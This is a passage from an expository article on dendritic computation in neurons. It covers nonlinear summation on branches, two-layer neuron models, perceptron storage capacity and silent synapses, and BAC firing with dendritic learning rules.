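| Either side of a branch point, 30–50 micrometres apart | Nearly linear, with a slight boost for very strong inputs |
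| Different branches | Linear, with a slight boost for very strong inputs |

For close inputs on one branch, amplification began on average when the response at the soma reached 3.3 mV (20 experiments), and the combined response was then about 2.6 times the expected sum. With single pulses instead of pairs, the threshold rose to 5.3 mV and the combined response was only about 1.9 times the expected sum. For inputs 45 to 80 micrometres apart, amplification began at 6.9 mV and added only about 28%. The result for different branches came from 14 experiments on 13 cells.

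Amplification alone would not have ruled out a point neuron, because its output function f can also curve upwards. But f depends only on the total input, so two pairs of inputs with the same expected total must produce the same response wherever they sit on the cell. Polsky and colleagues compared such pairs and found a difference that no f can produce: the response was more than twice the expected total when both inputs were on the same branch, but equal to it when they were on different branches.

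Drugs that block NMDA receptors removed the amplification in seven of ten cells, leaving linear or sublinear sums. In the other three, the drugs cut it by about 80%, and what remained looked like a small sodium spike. The drugs' effect also rules out the possibility that the two electrodes amplified the response only by exciting more axons together than they did separately. Completely blocking inhibitory synapses made little difference to the amplification.

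The results don't fit the 2003 model exactly. The model treats each end branch as one unit, but basal branches are often hundreds of micrometres long, and inputs far apart on the same branch behaved much like inputs on different ones. The unit seems to be a sliding window a few tens of micrometres long, without sharp boundaries, so a single branch may hold several. The experiments also stayed below the threshold for output spikes and never used more than two branches at once, so they are stronger evidence for nonlinear summation within a branch than for simple addition across dozens of active branches.

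There is also some disagreement about the shape of s. Polsky and colleagues described it as sigmoidal, and Singh and Zald (2015), in *A simple transfer function for nonlinear dendritic integration*, argue that this cannot be right. A sigmoid is symmetrical about its midpoint, which the 2004 data put at roughly 4 mV at the soma. It would therefore have to curve as much below the midpoint as above it, whereas weak inputs actually add in a straight line. It would also leave inhibition very little room to lower the voltage. They propose a straight line plus a sigmoid:

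branch response = x + c / (1 + e^(−a(x − d)))

Here x is the summed input, d sets the threshold, c is the size of the boost and a is its steepness. Soft upper and lower limits then bound the result. Singh and Zald point out that the curve in the 2003 model already had roughly this shape, even though people usually call its branches sigmoidal.

### A task for two branches

A cell with four on/off inputs, A, B, C and D, has to fire when A and B are both on, or when C and D are both on. It must stay silent when only A and C are on, or only B and D. If a linear threshold unit could do this, its weights and bias would have to satisfy:

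- w_A + w_B + b ≥ 0
- w_C + w_D + b ≥ 0
- w_A + w_C + b < 0
- w_B + w_D + b < 0

Adding the first two lines gives w_A + w_B + w_C + w_D + 2b ≥ 0. Adding the last two requires the same expression to be less than zero. No weights can satisfy both, even if some are negative.

Two branches are enough for an example. Suppose inputs A and B are close together on branch 1, and C and D are close together on branch 2. Each input alone raises the voltage at the soma by 2 mV, but two on the same branch raise it by 10 mV because the branch amplifies them. The cell fires when the rise reaches 8 mV. The slice experiments suggest a rise close to 10 mV when the expected sum is 4 mV, but the firing threshold is invented.

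| Inputs on | From branch 1 | From branch 2 | Total at the soma | Fires? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 mV | 0 mV | 10 mV | Yes |
| C and D | 0 mV | 10 mV | 10 mV | Yes |
| A and C | 2 mV | 2 mV | 4 mV | No |
| B and D | 2 mV | 2 mV | 4 mV | No |

All four synapses have the same strength, so only their positions determine which pairs of inputs make the cell fire. If B and C swapped places, the cell would fire for A with C and for B with D instead.

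The example works only if the cell receives little other input. Four more branches with one active input each would add 8 mV, enough to fire the cell without A, B, C or D. A real cell would need inhibition, or a higher threshold, to keep scattered background input from masking the pairs it is supposed to detect.

### XOR still needs inhibition

The same two branches cannot compute XOR if every input is excitatory. XOR requires the cell to go silent when a second input joins the first. But a second excitatory input never lowers the total input to any branch, so if s never falls as its input grows, the soma's total is at least as large with both inputs on as with one. This is true however many branches there are and however steep s is. The argument fails only for a branch whose response drops when its input gets too strong, which researchers later reported in human cortex.

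Inhibition solves the problem if it acts on separate branches. Suppose input A excites branch 1 and inhibits branch 2, and input B does the reverse, all with equal strength. Each branch responds only if its excitation exceeds its inhibition, and the soma fires if either branch responds. Branch 1 responds to A alone and branch 2 to B alone, so the cell fires in either case. When both inputs are on, excitation and inhibition cancel on each branch, and the cell stays silent.

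A point neuron with the same synapses could not do this, because each input's excitation and inhibition would cancel in the single sum. But an axon that excites one branch does not normally inhibit another, so A and B would each need an inhibitory cell in between. The circuit would then have three cells, not counting the inputs, the same number as the circuit of point neurons that computes XOR.

*The gradient clusteron* (Moldwin, Kalmenson and Segev, 2021) describes a single model dendrite that computes XOR by multiplying neighbouring inputs together. Each synapse's effect is its weighted input times the sum of all the weighted inputs on the dendrite, with distant ones counting for less. If two inputs are at the same location with weights of 1 and −1, the total is (x₁ − x₂)², which is XOR for on/off inputs. Training could change both the weights and the positions of the synapses, and the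 model learned XOR from arbitrary starting points. When the input with the negative weight is active alone, squaring makes its effect positive, so it excites the cell. This is odd as a model of biology, because an ordinary inhibitory synapse doesn't do that.

### The same cell drawn as a network

Any two-layer neuron can also be redrawn as a network of point neurons that gives the same output for every input. The network has one point neuron for each branch, with that branch's inputs and weights and the curve s. These neurons all connect to one more point neuron, which has the weights v and the output function g.

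The curve s is not a standard activation function in artificial networks, but three ReLU units can approximate it for excitatory input. The first supplies the initial straight line, the second adds a steep rise at the threshold, and the third cancels the slope where the branch saturates. So a two-layer neuron can compute more on its own, without expanding the set of functions that networks can represent.

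A pyramidal cell with 8,000 synapses on 40 branches is equivalent to a network of 41 point neurons, if each can use the curve s. The network has 8,000 input weights and 40 weights between its two layers, as many as the original cell. Dendrites therefore reduce the number of cells, and of axons needed to connect them, but not the number of weights. This could be a large advantage for an animal, which has to grow and feed every cell. A computer has to store and multiply the weights either way, so the equivalence alone gives no reason to expect a gain from adding dendrites to an artificial network.

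The redrawn network is also more restricted than an ordinary artificial network, in which a hidden unit can send its output to every unit in the next layer. A branch's response goes mainly to its own soma, so two cells that both need to detect "A and B" must each bring those inputs together on a branch of their own. To learn new pairs, a cell may have to move synapses as well as adjust their strength. How many patterns it can store depends partly on how freely it can move them.

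### Why other experiments found plain addition

Cash and Yuste (1999) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Linear summation of excitatory inputs by CA1 pyramidal neurons*, five years before Polsky and colleagues. In slices of rat hippocampus, they delivered pairs of excitatory inputs all over the dendrites of CA1 cells, either by stimulating synapses or by using an electric current to eject glutamate from a fine pipette. Most pairs added linearly, because active channels boosted the inputs by about as much as mutual interference reduced them. Cash and Yuste called this "active linearity" and suggested that complicated dendritic trees might use simple arithmetic.

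The two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions, because Polsky and colleagues also found linear summation in most of their arrangements. Inputs on different branches added linearly, and so did inputs far apart on the same branch. A study that spread its input pairs widely over the cell would mostly sample those cases.

An experiment that tests only one input strength can miss the amplification, even when the two inputs are close together. In the 2004 experiments too, close pairs added linearly below about 3 mV at the soma. At high strengths the sum became sublinear, often because one input had already triggered a dendritic spike by itself. As the sum changes from superlinear to sublinear with increasing strength, it must at some point equal the linear prediction.

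This probably also explains why Araya, Eisenthal and Yuste found linear sums in the same kind of dendrite that Polsky and colleagues studied. In *Dendritic spines linearize the summation of excitatory potentials*, they used a laser to release glutamate at individual spines on basal dendrites of mouse layer 5 cells. Inputs delivered directly to the dendrite's shaft summed sublinearly, which suggests that spines reduce the interference between neighbouring inputs. *Input transformation by dendritic spines of pyramidal neurons*, a review, reports that the spine experiments activated only two or three spines at a time. In other experiments it cites, researchers activated up to about 20 spines within 20 micrometres, and the inputs again added linearly until there were enough to set off a dendritic spike.

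The importance of timing also depends on the cell. In the layer 5 cells, two inputs could boost each other when they arrived up to 40 milliseconds apart, though the effect weakened after 15 to 25. Attila Losonczy and Jeffrey Magee found a far narrower window in side branches of CA1 cells, where about 20 inputs had to arrive within about 6 milliseconds to trigger a dendritic spike. Inputs that were equally close together on the branch but less synchronized added linearly. So CA1 cells, in which Cash and Yuste found linear addition, can also amplify inputs, but under stricter conditions.

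Differences in the strength, placement and timing of inputs may be enough to reconcile the slice experiments, but we still don't know how often a working brain meets the conditions for amplification, because in a slice the experimenter decides where and when inputs arrive. Finding out requires studying living animals and learning whether inputs that are active together connect to the same stretch of dendrite.

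Whether a cell's voltages add linearly also doesn't always show whether its firing will. Oviedo and Reyes (2012), in *Integration of Subthreshold and Suprathreshold Excitatory Barrages along the Somatodendritic Axis*, injected currents that imitated a stream of synaptic inputs into the soma and apical dendrite of rat layer 5 cells. Below the firing threshold, small streams added linearly and larger ones supralinearly. Once the cells were firing repeatedly, the way the inputs combined varied more. *Effects of Neural Morphology and Input Distribution on Synaptic Processing* describes simulations in which input to two or five dendrites together made a layer 2/3 cell, but not a layer 5 cell, fire far more spikes than addition predicted. The second layer of the two-layer model, which adds the branches' outputs, may therefore suit some pyramidal cells better than others.

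Averaging over several cells can smooth out the nonlinearities. Parameshwaran and Bhalla (2012), in *Summation in the Hippocampal CA3-CA1 Network Remains Robustly Linear Following Inhibitory Modulation*, stimulated different combinations of inputs and used a calcium dye to record spiking in groups of 2 to 10 CA1 cells. The groups' combined responses added linearly, even though each cell has a firing threshold. This helps theories that need only a group's average output, but it doesn't show that any single cell adds linearly.

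### Tufts, granule cells and interneurons

The two-layer model is least accurate in the apical tuft. Eberhardt, Herz and Häusler (2019), in *Tuft dendrites of pyramidal neurons operate as feedback-modulated functional subunits*, tested it on a simulated CA1 cell with brief inputs too weak to make the cell fire. The model failed in the tuft when it treated the branches as independent units whose responses flow only towards the soma, but it worked for most of them once the output layer could feed back into the branches' inputs. A tuft branch's response therefore depends partly on what the other branches are doing.

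Models of some small cells don't need two layers. Granule cells in the cerebellum have dendrites so short that voltage spreads easily between them. In *Global and Multiplexed Dendritic Computations under In Vivo-like Conditions*, a model with a single linear sum reproduced the voltage at the soma of a simulated granule cell with 95% accuracy.

Interneurons are mostly inhibitory cells that regulate local circuits, and researchers have often treated one common type, the fast-spiking basket cell, as a point neuron. In *Challenging the point neuron dogma*, Tzilivaki, Kastellakis and Poirazi (2019) simulated eight of these cells, using the shapes of five real ones from rat hippocampus and three from mouse prefrontal cortex. Every simulated cell had two kinds of branch. Large-volume branches produced sodium spikes and summed inputs supralinearly, while small-volume branches summed them sublinearly.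 The difference came from the branches' shape, since all of them had the same channels. In a small branch, the voltage rose so fast that it opened potassium channels, which cut the response short before a spike could start.

The team then tried to predict each cell's firing rate from the number of active synapses on each branch. With 60 synapses active in varying places, a linear model explained an average of 50% of the variance across the eight cells, and a two-layer model explained 80%. The two-layer model did better in every cell. However, the comparison somewhat favored it, because the linear model lacked the curved output function that even an ordinary point neuron has. Adding one might have closed part of the gap.

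These simulated cells fired faster when their inputs were scattered than when they were grouped on a few branches, whereas the amplification in pyramidal cells would favour grouped inputs. Sublinear branches can still compute things that a single sum cannot. Suppose the four inputs from before are arranged the same way, with A and B on one branch and C and D on another, but two inputs on the same branch now give 3 mV instead of 10. With a threshold of 3.5 mV, the cell fires for A with C and for B with D, which give 4 mV each, but not for A with B or C with D. No linear threshold unit can do this either, which follows from the same four inequalities with their signs reversed. In 2019, it was still unknown whether real basket cells work this way. Experiments had found supralinear and sublinear branches in different types of interneuron, but nobody had reported both in the same cell.

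## How many patterns one neuron can store

Real neurons have thousands of inputs, so theorists also ask how much a single unit can learn, which they call its capacity. To measure it, they generate random input patterns, choose at random whether the unit should fire for each one, and find the largest number of patterns for which some set of weights gives every answer correctly. Because the patterns and answers are random, there are no regularities to exploit, and the unit has to memorise every answer. Theorists usually express capacity as the number of patterns per adjustable weight.

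### Two patterns per weight

A linear threshold unit can learn about two random patterns for each of its weights, including the bias. Cover (1964) proved this in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* by counting the labellings the unit can produce. There are 2ᵖ ways to label p patterns with "fire" or "stay silent". If the unit can produce C of them, a random labelling is learnable with probability C/2ᵖ.

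To find C, add the patterns one at a time. With two inputs, each pattern is a point on a plane and the unit draws a line between the two classes. Suppose that, for some labelling of the earlier points, a separating line can pass exactly through the new point. Nudging the line one way or the other then gives the new point either label, so one labelling becomes two. If no such line exists, the earlier labels already determine the new one. Forcing the line through a given point uses up one weight, so a unit with d weights follows the rule that Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, sets out:

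C(p + 1, d) = C(p, d) + C(p, d − 1)

For a unit with two inputs and a bias, d is 3. As long as no three points lie on one line, the counts are:

| Patterns | Possible labellings | Labellings the unit can produce | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| 4 | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| 5 | 32 | 22 | 69% |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | 50% |
| 7 | 128 | 44 | 34% |
| 8 | 256 | 58 | 23% |

If the four points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are XOR and its opposite. The share falls to exactly one half at six patterns, which is twice the number of weights. For any d, the share is one half when there are twice as many patterns as weights. The drop around that point is sharper when there are more weights. With 100 weights, the unit can almost certainly learn 150 random patterns, but it has less than a 0.1% chance of learning 250.

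Memorising patterns doesn't determine how a unit will respond to new ones. A new pattern is ambiguous if some sets of weights that fit all the old patterns make the unit fire for it and others don't. Cover also calculated how often this happens. By his formula, a unit with 100 weights that has learned 200 random patterns leaves about 89% of new ones ambiguous.

### When weights cannot be negative

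Most of the synapses in these models are excitatory, so their weights can't fall below zero. With this constraint, the unit can't compute any function in which an extra input should switch it off. A linear threshold unit can otherwise compute 14 functions of two on/off inputs, but here it can compute only six: always fire, never fire, copy the first input, copy the second, AND and OR.

When there are many inputs, half of them are on in each pattern, and half of the patterns require a spike, the capacity falls from two patterns per weight to one. At that limit, exactly half the weights are zero, so we can roughly picture each of the others as still storing two patterns.

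### The Purkinje cell as a perceptron

David Marr in 1969 and James Albus in 1971 proposed that the cerebellum's Purkinje cells learn like perceptrons. In the rat, each Purkinje cell receives synapses from about 150,000 granule cells, which are tiny excitatory neurons. It also receives input from a climbing fibre, whose activity is related to errors of movement and could provide the teaching signal.

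Brunel, Hakim and colleagues (2004), in *Optimal Information Storage and the Distribution of Synaptic Weights*, used the analogy to predict a measurable property of neurons, the distribution of their synaptic weights. They calculated this distribution for a perceptron that has only excitatory synapses and has stored as many patterns as it can. They counted a pattern as stored only if its total input was on the correct side of the threshold by a set margin, because noise could change the answer if the total were too close.

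They found that at least half of the synapses should be silent, meaning present but without effect. The other weights should follow the tail of a bell curve, with many weak synapses and few strong ones. A wider margin makes storage more reliable but lowers the capacity and silences more synapses. In simulated training, many patterns at first made the cell fire when it shouldn't, and each such error weakened all the active synapses. Many of these synapses eventually reached zero, the lowest possible weight, and became silent.

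The team also checked whether Purkinje cells add their inputs like a perceptron. In slices of rat cerebellum, two inputs that arrived together produced a response 95% as large as the sum of their separate responses. Inhibition followed the excitation so quickly that inputs more than a few milliseconds apart hardly added, so it is reasonable to treat each moment as a separate pattern. The inputs were small, so the experiment doesn't rule out stronger interactions when many neighbouring synapses are active.

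For the weights, Brunel and colleagues used earlier recordings of 104 connections between granule cells and Purkinje cells. Anatomical evidence suggested that about half of the granule cells whose fibres pass through a Purkinje cell's dendrites connect to it, but electrodes detected a connection in only about a tenth of the pairs tested, so they concluded that around 80% of the synapses were silent. The predicted curve fitted the strengths of the remaining synapses well.

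They estimated from the fit that one Purkinje cell stores about 40,000 associations, or 0.26 per synapse, which amounts to about 5 kilobytes of information. Albus had suggested 200,000 associations, using Cover's formula with no margin and no restriction on the sign of the weights.

The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it may seem. The theory requires a majority of silent synapses, but the exact share depends on the margin, which the team chose to fit the data. If only half of the synapses were silent, the same method would give a storage estimate of about 69,000 associations. The fitted margin was only about 0.8 mV, and Brunel and colleagues thought that noise in a living cell would often exceed what it could tolerate. They suggested that single Purkinje cells store associations unreliably and that their target cells average out the errors.

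Real Purkinje cells vary their firing rate rather than just firing or not firing. Clopath and Brunel (2013) included this variation in their model in *Optimal Properties of Analog Perceptrons with Excitatory Weights* and still predicted a large share of silent synapses.

Silent synapses, which have no effect on the cell, allow it to learn something new later. If a Purkinje cell discarded these synapses, its capacity for new associations would shrink to about a fifth.

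### Weights inside the branches

Cover's limit also applies to a unit that combines its inputs in fixed ways and then sums the results with adjustable weights, as Rosenblatt's perceptron did with its A-units. Extra combinations raise capacity only because each one adds another weight. A cell with nonlinear branches can exceed the limit because its adjustable weights come before the nonlinearity.

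Lauditi, Malatesta and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Dendritic Nonlinearities on the Computational Capabilities of Neurons*, calculated how much such a cell gains. They restricted the two-layer model so that each input contacts only one branch, no weight is negative, and every branch has the same influence on the soma. Physicists call this layout a tree committee machine. Inhibition is represented by two fixed thresholds. One is subtracted from the total on each branch, and the summed branch outputs must exceed the other before the cell fires.

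For the branch curve, the team fitted a formula to the measurements by Polsky and colleagues. If x is a branch's total input after inhibition, its output is:

- 0 when x is negative
- x when x is between 0 and 0.33
- 1.34 / (1 + e^(−15(x − 0.33))) − 0.34 when x is above 0.33

An output of 1 corresponds to about 15 mV, so the straight part of the curve ends at about 5 mV.

Capacity in this model depends strongly on the inhibition of the branches. A branch's average excitation has to balance its inhibition, so weak inhibition requires weak synapses. The branch then stays on the straight part of its curve, and the cell stores one pattern per synapse, like a perceptron with the same restriction on its weights. Stronger inhibition requires stronger synapses, so the branch's total input varies more from pattern to pattern and reaches the steep and flat parts of the curve.

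The calculated capacity keeps rising as inhibition gets stronger, but this is an upper bound for a cell with infinitely many branches, and a real cell can't keep gaining this way. Even if each branch were a perfect on/off switch and weights could take either sign, in theory capacity would grow only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of branches. Going from 30 branches to 100 would raise capacity by only about 16%.

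Lauditi and colleagues also trained a simulated cell with 999 synapses on 27 branches. They used gradient descent, the method used to train artificial networks, which adjusts weights in small steps to reduce error. Any weight that became negative was set to zero. The best version learned 2.4 patterns per synapse, while a linear neuron with the same number of synapses and the same restriction on weights reached its limit of 1.

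That is a large improvement, but a perceptron whose weights could take either sign would store 2, so the branches make up for the loss of negative weights and add roughly 20%. The simulated cell had a firing threshold of 0.5 in the model's units, whereas the team estimated 0.01 to 0.2 for real neurons. The calculated capacity depends strongly on this threshold, so a realistic cell might not reach 2.4.

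The branched cell also needed fewer passes through the data to learn half a pattern per synapse, a load both cells could learn perfectly. It made fewer mistakes when the team flipped some of its inputs or added random errors to its weights.

The team tested generalisation on images that the cells had not seen in training. The tasks were to tell odd from even handwritten digits, separate two groups of clothing, and distinguish birds from ships. The branched cell did better on all three. But when the team split all ten classes of the bird-and-ship collection into two arbitrary groups, its error was about 40%, not much better than guessing.

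Learning in this model needs only three signals at each synapse: whether its input was active, how steeply its branch was responding, and the error in the whole cell's output. The first two are available locally. In a Purkinje cell, the climbing fibre could supply the third, but Lauditi and colleagues regard a similar error signal in cortical pyramidal cells as more speculative.

### Why the branched cell has so many silent synapses

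At full capacity and with no safety margin, 50% of the synapses are silent in the perceptron with excitatory weights. In the branched model, the calculated share rises to about 80% as inhibition increases, and the trained cells reached up to 70%.

The equations suggest a reason. Inhibition fixes the average weight on a branch, but the branch uses its nonlinear range only if its total input varies widely between patterns. Concentrating the same total weight in fewer synapses increases that variation. Take ten synapses, each active half of the time. If each has a weight of 1, the total input averages 5 and typically varies by about 1.6. If two have a weight of 5 and the other eight are silent, with a weight of 0, the total input still averages 5 but typically varies by about 3.5.

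A perceptron also needs a wide spread of totals if it has to keep them far from the threshold, so a safety margin silences more of its synapses. The branched cell's nonlinearity creates a similar need even without a margin, and adding one changes the share of silent synapses only a little. When the margin is large, the comparison reverses and the perceptron has more silent synapses than the branched cell.

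Counting silent synapses therefore can't show which model is right. In an earlier conference version of the work, *Impact of dendritic non-linearities on the computational capabilities of neurons*, Baldassi, Brunel and colleagues (2024) matched the branched model to data from cortical pyramidal cells, in which about 90% of possible connections appear to be silent. But they adjusted the model's thresholds to produce the 90%, and a perceptron with a large enough margin can reach the same figure.

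### Choosing which inputs share a branch

In 2001, Panayiota Poirazi and Bartlett Mel found a much larger gain in a model where learning could change which inputs contacted which branch. According to the review *Dendrites and Efficiency*, combining this rewiring with nonlinear branches increased storage by an order of magnitude.

Their estimate counts the different ways to wire a cell. Suppose the inputs A, B, C and D each form one synapse of equal strength, and the cell has two branches with room for two synapses each. A linear cell responds the same way to every arrangement, because the sum is always A + B + C + D. A cell with nonlinear branches can distinguish three arrangements: A with B and C with D, A with C and B with D, or A with D and B with C.

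*Of mice and men*, a comparison of human and mouse neurons, gives the general formulas. For d inputs and s synapses, spread over m branches with k synapses each, the capacities are:

linear cell: 2 log₂ [(s + d − 1) choose s]

branched cell: 2 log₂ [(B + m − 1) choose m], where B = (k + d − 1) choose k

B is the number of different ways to fill one branch. With 1,000 inputs and 10,000 synapses, the linear cell can store about 9,600 bits. Spreading the synapses over 100 branches raises this to about 95,000 bits, and over 1,000 short branches to about 139,000. In an earlier paper, *Memory Capacity of Linear vs. Nonlinear Models of Dendritic Integration*, Poirazi and Mel also found the largest gains in cells with many small branches. They trained both kinds of model on random patterns, and the branched one readily achieved the predicted gains.

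The tenfold gain and the 2.4 patterns per synapse measure different things. Lauditi and colleagues fixed the position of every synapse and let its strength take any non-negative value. The counting formulas give all synapses the same strength and let any input connect to any branch. These assumptions put a linear cell at a disadvantage, because it can only vary how many synapses each input has. A real neuron probably has less choice of branches, since an axon has to pass close to a branch before it can form a synapse there. Chklovskii, Mel and Svoboda noted that learning by rewiring also requires more elaborate biological machinery and takes longer than changing synaptic strengths.

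Researchers now use such estimates to compare species. *Morpho-electric diversity of human hippocampal CA1 pyramidal neurons* estimates that human cells have 11 times the capacity of mouse cells because they have more branches and more synapses. Nobody measured the cells' memories, so the figure depends on the assumption that each counted branch works as a separate unit.

### Saturating branches and coarse weights

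Romain Cazé, Mark Humphries and Boris Gutkin showed in 2013 that even a neuron with purely passive dendrites can compute functions that are not linearly separable. It can do so because its branches saturate, as in the basket-cell example.

Saturation can also help with functions that a perceptron could compute in principle. Some of these require very precise weights, and in the worst cases the range of weights needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Neither real synapses nor synapses on a chip can hold their strength that precisely.

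Cazé and Stimberg (2020), in *Dendritic neurons can perform linearly separable computations with low resolution synaptic weights*, give an example in which a cell must fire when one special input is active together with at least one of the others. Suppose there are nine others, each with a weight of 1. These nine must not fire the cell without the special input, so the threshold has to be above 9. The special input plus any one of the others must fire it, so the special weight has to be above 8, which means at least 9 if weights are whole numbers. With 99 others, it would have to be at least 99.

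Two saturating branches remove the problem, since every weight can be 1 however many inputs there are. The special input goes on one branch and all the others go on the second. Each branch contributes at most 1, so with a threshold of 2 the cell fires only when both branches are active.

In a more realistic simulation with two passive dendrites and three synapses, Cazé and Stimberg gave every synapse the same effect on the soma. Two active synapses raised the soma's voltage by 9.3 mV when they were on different dendrites, but by only 6.2 mV when they were on the same one. This difference was enough for the cell to fire in the right cases. Saturation was imperfect, however, since the larger rise was 1.5 times the smaller rather than twice it. If the second dendrite had dozens of inputs instead of two, they might together fire the cell without the special input.

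Cazé, Teleńczuk and Destexhe (2016), in *Computing threshold functions using dendrites*, used an exhaustive search to compare a linear threshold unit with a unit that has saturating branches. They represented the strength of an input by its number of identical synapses. To compute every linearly separable function of five excitatory inputs, the linear unit needed up to six synapses per input, while the branched unit needed at most two. When each input could have only one synapse, the linear unit could compute 81 functions and the branched unit 332.

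The saving could be useful to engineers, because synapses can take up ten times as much space as neurons on a brain-inspired chip. But the search stopped at six inputs, and building the branches would reduce any saving from the simpler synapses.

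## Cortical cells that detect input arriving at both ends

In the two-layer model, branches pass their responses only towards the soma. In a layer 5 pyramidal cell, each output spike also travels back up the apical dendrite, and if it meets the right input there, the cell fires a burst.

A layer 5 cell in a rodent has about 10,000 synapses, according to *Burst control*. About a fifth of them come from nearby cells and a tenth from the thalamus, which relays signals from the senses. Other cortical areas also send feedback, much of it to the apical tuft. Fişek, Herrmann and colleagues (2023) found in *Cortico-cortical feedback engages active dendrites in visual cortex* that, in mice, some feedback from a higher visual area sums nonlinearly in apical dendrites of the primary visual cortex.

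The cell can start a spike in two places. Inputs to the basal and lower apical dendrites mainly affect the axon, which starts sodium spikes. Inputs to the tuft mainly affect a zone in the upper apical dendrite, more than half a millimetre from the soma, which can start calcium spikes.

### How two inputs produce a burst

An EPSP in the tuft almost disappears before it reaches the soma, but Larkum, Zhu and Sakmann (1999), in *A new cellular mechanism for coupling inputs arriving at different cortical layers*, showed that it can still have a large effect on the cell's output. They used slices of cortex from rats four to eight weeks old and placed up to three electrodes on one cell, at the soma and along the apical dendrite. Through these they injected brief currents, with the dendritic ones shaped to imitate an EPSP. In one cell, the farthest electrode was 770 micrometres from the soma:

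| Current injected | Effect in the upper dendrite | Effect at the soma |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 nanoamperes (nA) into the dendrite | No calcium spike | A rise of 1.4 mV, no spike |
| A pulse into the soma | A weakened back-propagating spike | One spike |
| Both, with the dendritic current 5 milliseconds later | A calcium spike | A burst of spikes |
| 1.2 nA into the dendrite | A calcium spike | Spikes, without any somatic current |

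The somatic spike shrinks and widens as it travels up the dendrite. Neither this weakened spike nor the EPSP is large enough to start a calcium spike alone, but together they cross the threshold. The calcium spike then sends enough current down to the axon to make it fire again.

Larkum and colleagues called this BAC firing, short for back-propagating action potential activated calcium spike firing. It occurred in all 27 cells they tested. Each cell fired two or three spikes (2.2 on average), including the one that the somatic current had triggered, at about 100 per second. The dendritic current averaged 1.1 nA, about half of what was needed to trigger a calcium spike without the back-propagating spike.

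The dendritic current worked best when it began 3 to 7 milliseconds after the somatic spike. When it began 10 to 130 milliseconds after the spike, the dendrite needed slightly more current than it did without a somatic spike.

Synaptic input produced the effect less reliably than injected current. When the team paired a somatic spike with stimulation of fibres in layer 1, where the tuft lies, only 3 of 10 cells produced a full calcium spike. In the others the calcium spike was smaller or absent. After drugs weakened inhibition, the calcium spike appeared in all three cells tested.

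Not all layer 5 cells have this mechanism. *Apical length governs computational diversity of layer 5 pyramidal neurons* reports that thick-tufted cells in the mouse visual area V2m lack BAC firing, even when a drug blocks one type of inhibitory receptor.

### Why one weighted sum does not fit

Like the amplification on single branches, the burst alone doesn't rule out a point neuron, because a point neuron with a steep output function could also produce the burst. Doubling each input separately is a better test.

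Suppose a point neuron fires a burst whenever its weighted sum reaches a level θ. Let S be what the somatic pulse adds to the sum and D what the dendritic pulse adds. If the two together cause a burst, but twice the somatic pulse alone does not and neither does twice the dendritic pulse alone, then:

- S + D ≥ θ
- 2S < θ
- 2D < θ

Adding the last two lines and dividing by two gives S + D < θ, which contradicts the first line for any choice of weights.

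Larkum and colleagues didn't run exactly this test, but their results come close to it. In the cell in the table, doubling the dendritic current would give 0.6 nA, half the current the dendrite needed by itself. But in an average cell, doubling would bring the dendrite roughly to its threshold, so the argument is clearest for the more sensitive cells. When current entered at the soma, 21 of the 27 cells fired regularly rather than in bursts.

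As on other dendrites, a negative weight describes inhibition poorly. In one recording, a single spike in one inhibitory cell lowered the voltage by only 0.75 mV in the dendrite and 0.2 mV at the soma. But in all five cells tested, such an input abolished the calcium spike and the burst, leaving the first somatic spike intact. Stimulating many inhibitory fibres could prevent a burst up to 400 milliseconds later. Lowering the dendrite's voltage directly had no such effect, so the team suggested that inhibition works mainly by making the membrane leakier.

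A model needs only a little more structure to reproduce these results. *Simplified two-compartment neuron with calcium dynamics* models the soma as one compartment and the upper apical dendrite as another. The model fires two or three spikes when both compartments receive input together, as in the 1999 experiment. A modeller could also use two point neurons connected in both directions with suitable delays.

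How much the signal from soma to dendrite matters may depend on which aspect of the cell's output the rest of the brain uses. Eberhardt and colleagues needed this feedback to explain how their simulated tuft responded to brief inputs, but they found that a two-layer model without it could predict firing rates accurately.

### Learning needs an activity and an error

Some researchers think the apical dendrite mainly helps the cell learn. In backpropagation, the change to a weight depends on how active the input was and how much the receiving unit contributed to the network's error. A unit in a hidden layer therefore needs both an activity, which it sends forward, and an error, which comes back from the layers above. A point neuron has only one output and one internal total. If the error changed that total, the units above could not distinguish it from ordinary activity.

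Artificial networks avoid this problem because the computer stores each unit's activity, calculates the errors in a separate backward pass, and keeps the two sets of numbers apart in memory. The resulting slopes are exact, apart from rounding. Artificial networks can therefore learn with point neurons, and apical dendrites are more relevant to explaining how brains learn.

A brain can't easily copy the computer's method. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026), a review of learning models, describes two obstacles. The backward pass uses the same weights as the forward pass, but a synapse transmits in only one direction, so the feedback connections would have to acquire matching strengths. The errors also arrive late, when the neurons' activity may already have changed.

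Chemicals such as dopamine can signal to many cells at once that something went well or badly. But they spread slowly and carry much the same signal to every cell, whereas backpropagation gives each unit its own error. The review argues that a brain needs separate dendritic compartments to learn this powerfully with only local signals and no separate backward pass. It does not claim that the compartments would let artificial networks represent anything new, but it suggests that local learning could save energy on brain-inspired chips, because moving data between components uses much of the energy in today's hardware.

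### A model with the error in the apical dendrite

João Sacramento and colleagues published an influential model of this kind in 2018. Each of its pyramidal cells has a soma, a basal dendrite and an apical dendrite. The basal dendrite receives input from the layer below. The apical dendrite receives excitation from the layer above and inhibition from neighbouring interneurons.

The interneurons first learn, without a teaching signal, to imitate the activity of the layer above. Their inhibition then cancels the excitation coming down from that layer, so the apical dendrite stays at rest. When a teaching signal pushes the output layer towards the right answer, the excitation changes but the inhibition hardly does. The difference between them is the error, which appears as a voltage in the apical dendrite.

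This voltage moves the soma slightly away from the level that the basal input alone would produce. Each basal synapse then changes according to a rule that Robert Urbanczik and Walter Senn had introduced in 2014 for a simpler cell:

change in weight = η × [φ(u) − φ(v\*)] × r

Here r is the firing rate of the input and η sets the speed of learning. The function φ converts voltage to firing rate, u is the actual voltage at the soma, and v\* is the voltage the soma would have if only the basal dendrite drove it. The perceptron rule has the same form, with a target in place of φ(u) and the unit's output in place of φ(v\*).

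Suppose the soma's voltage is 0.5 times the basal voltage plus 0.4 times the apical voltage, all measured from rest, and φ leaves numbers unchanged. If the basal voltage is 10, v\* is 5. Before the teaching signal arrives, the apical dendrite receives +6 from above and −6 from the interneurons. These cancel, leaving its voltage at 0, so u is also 5 and the weights don't change.

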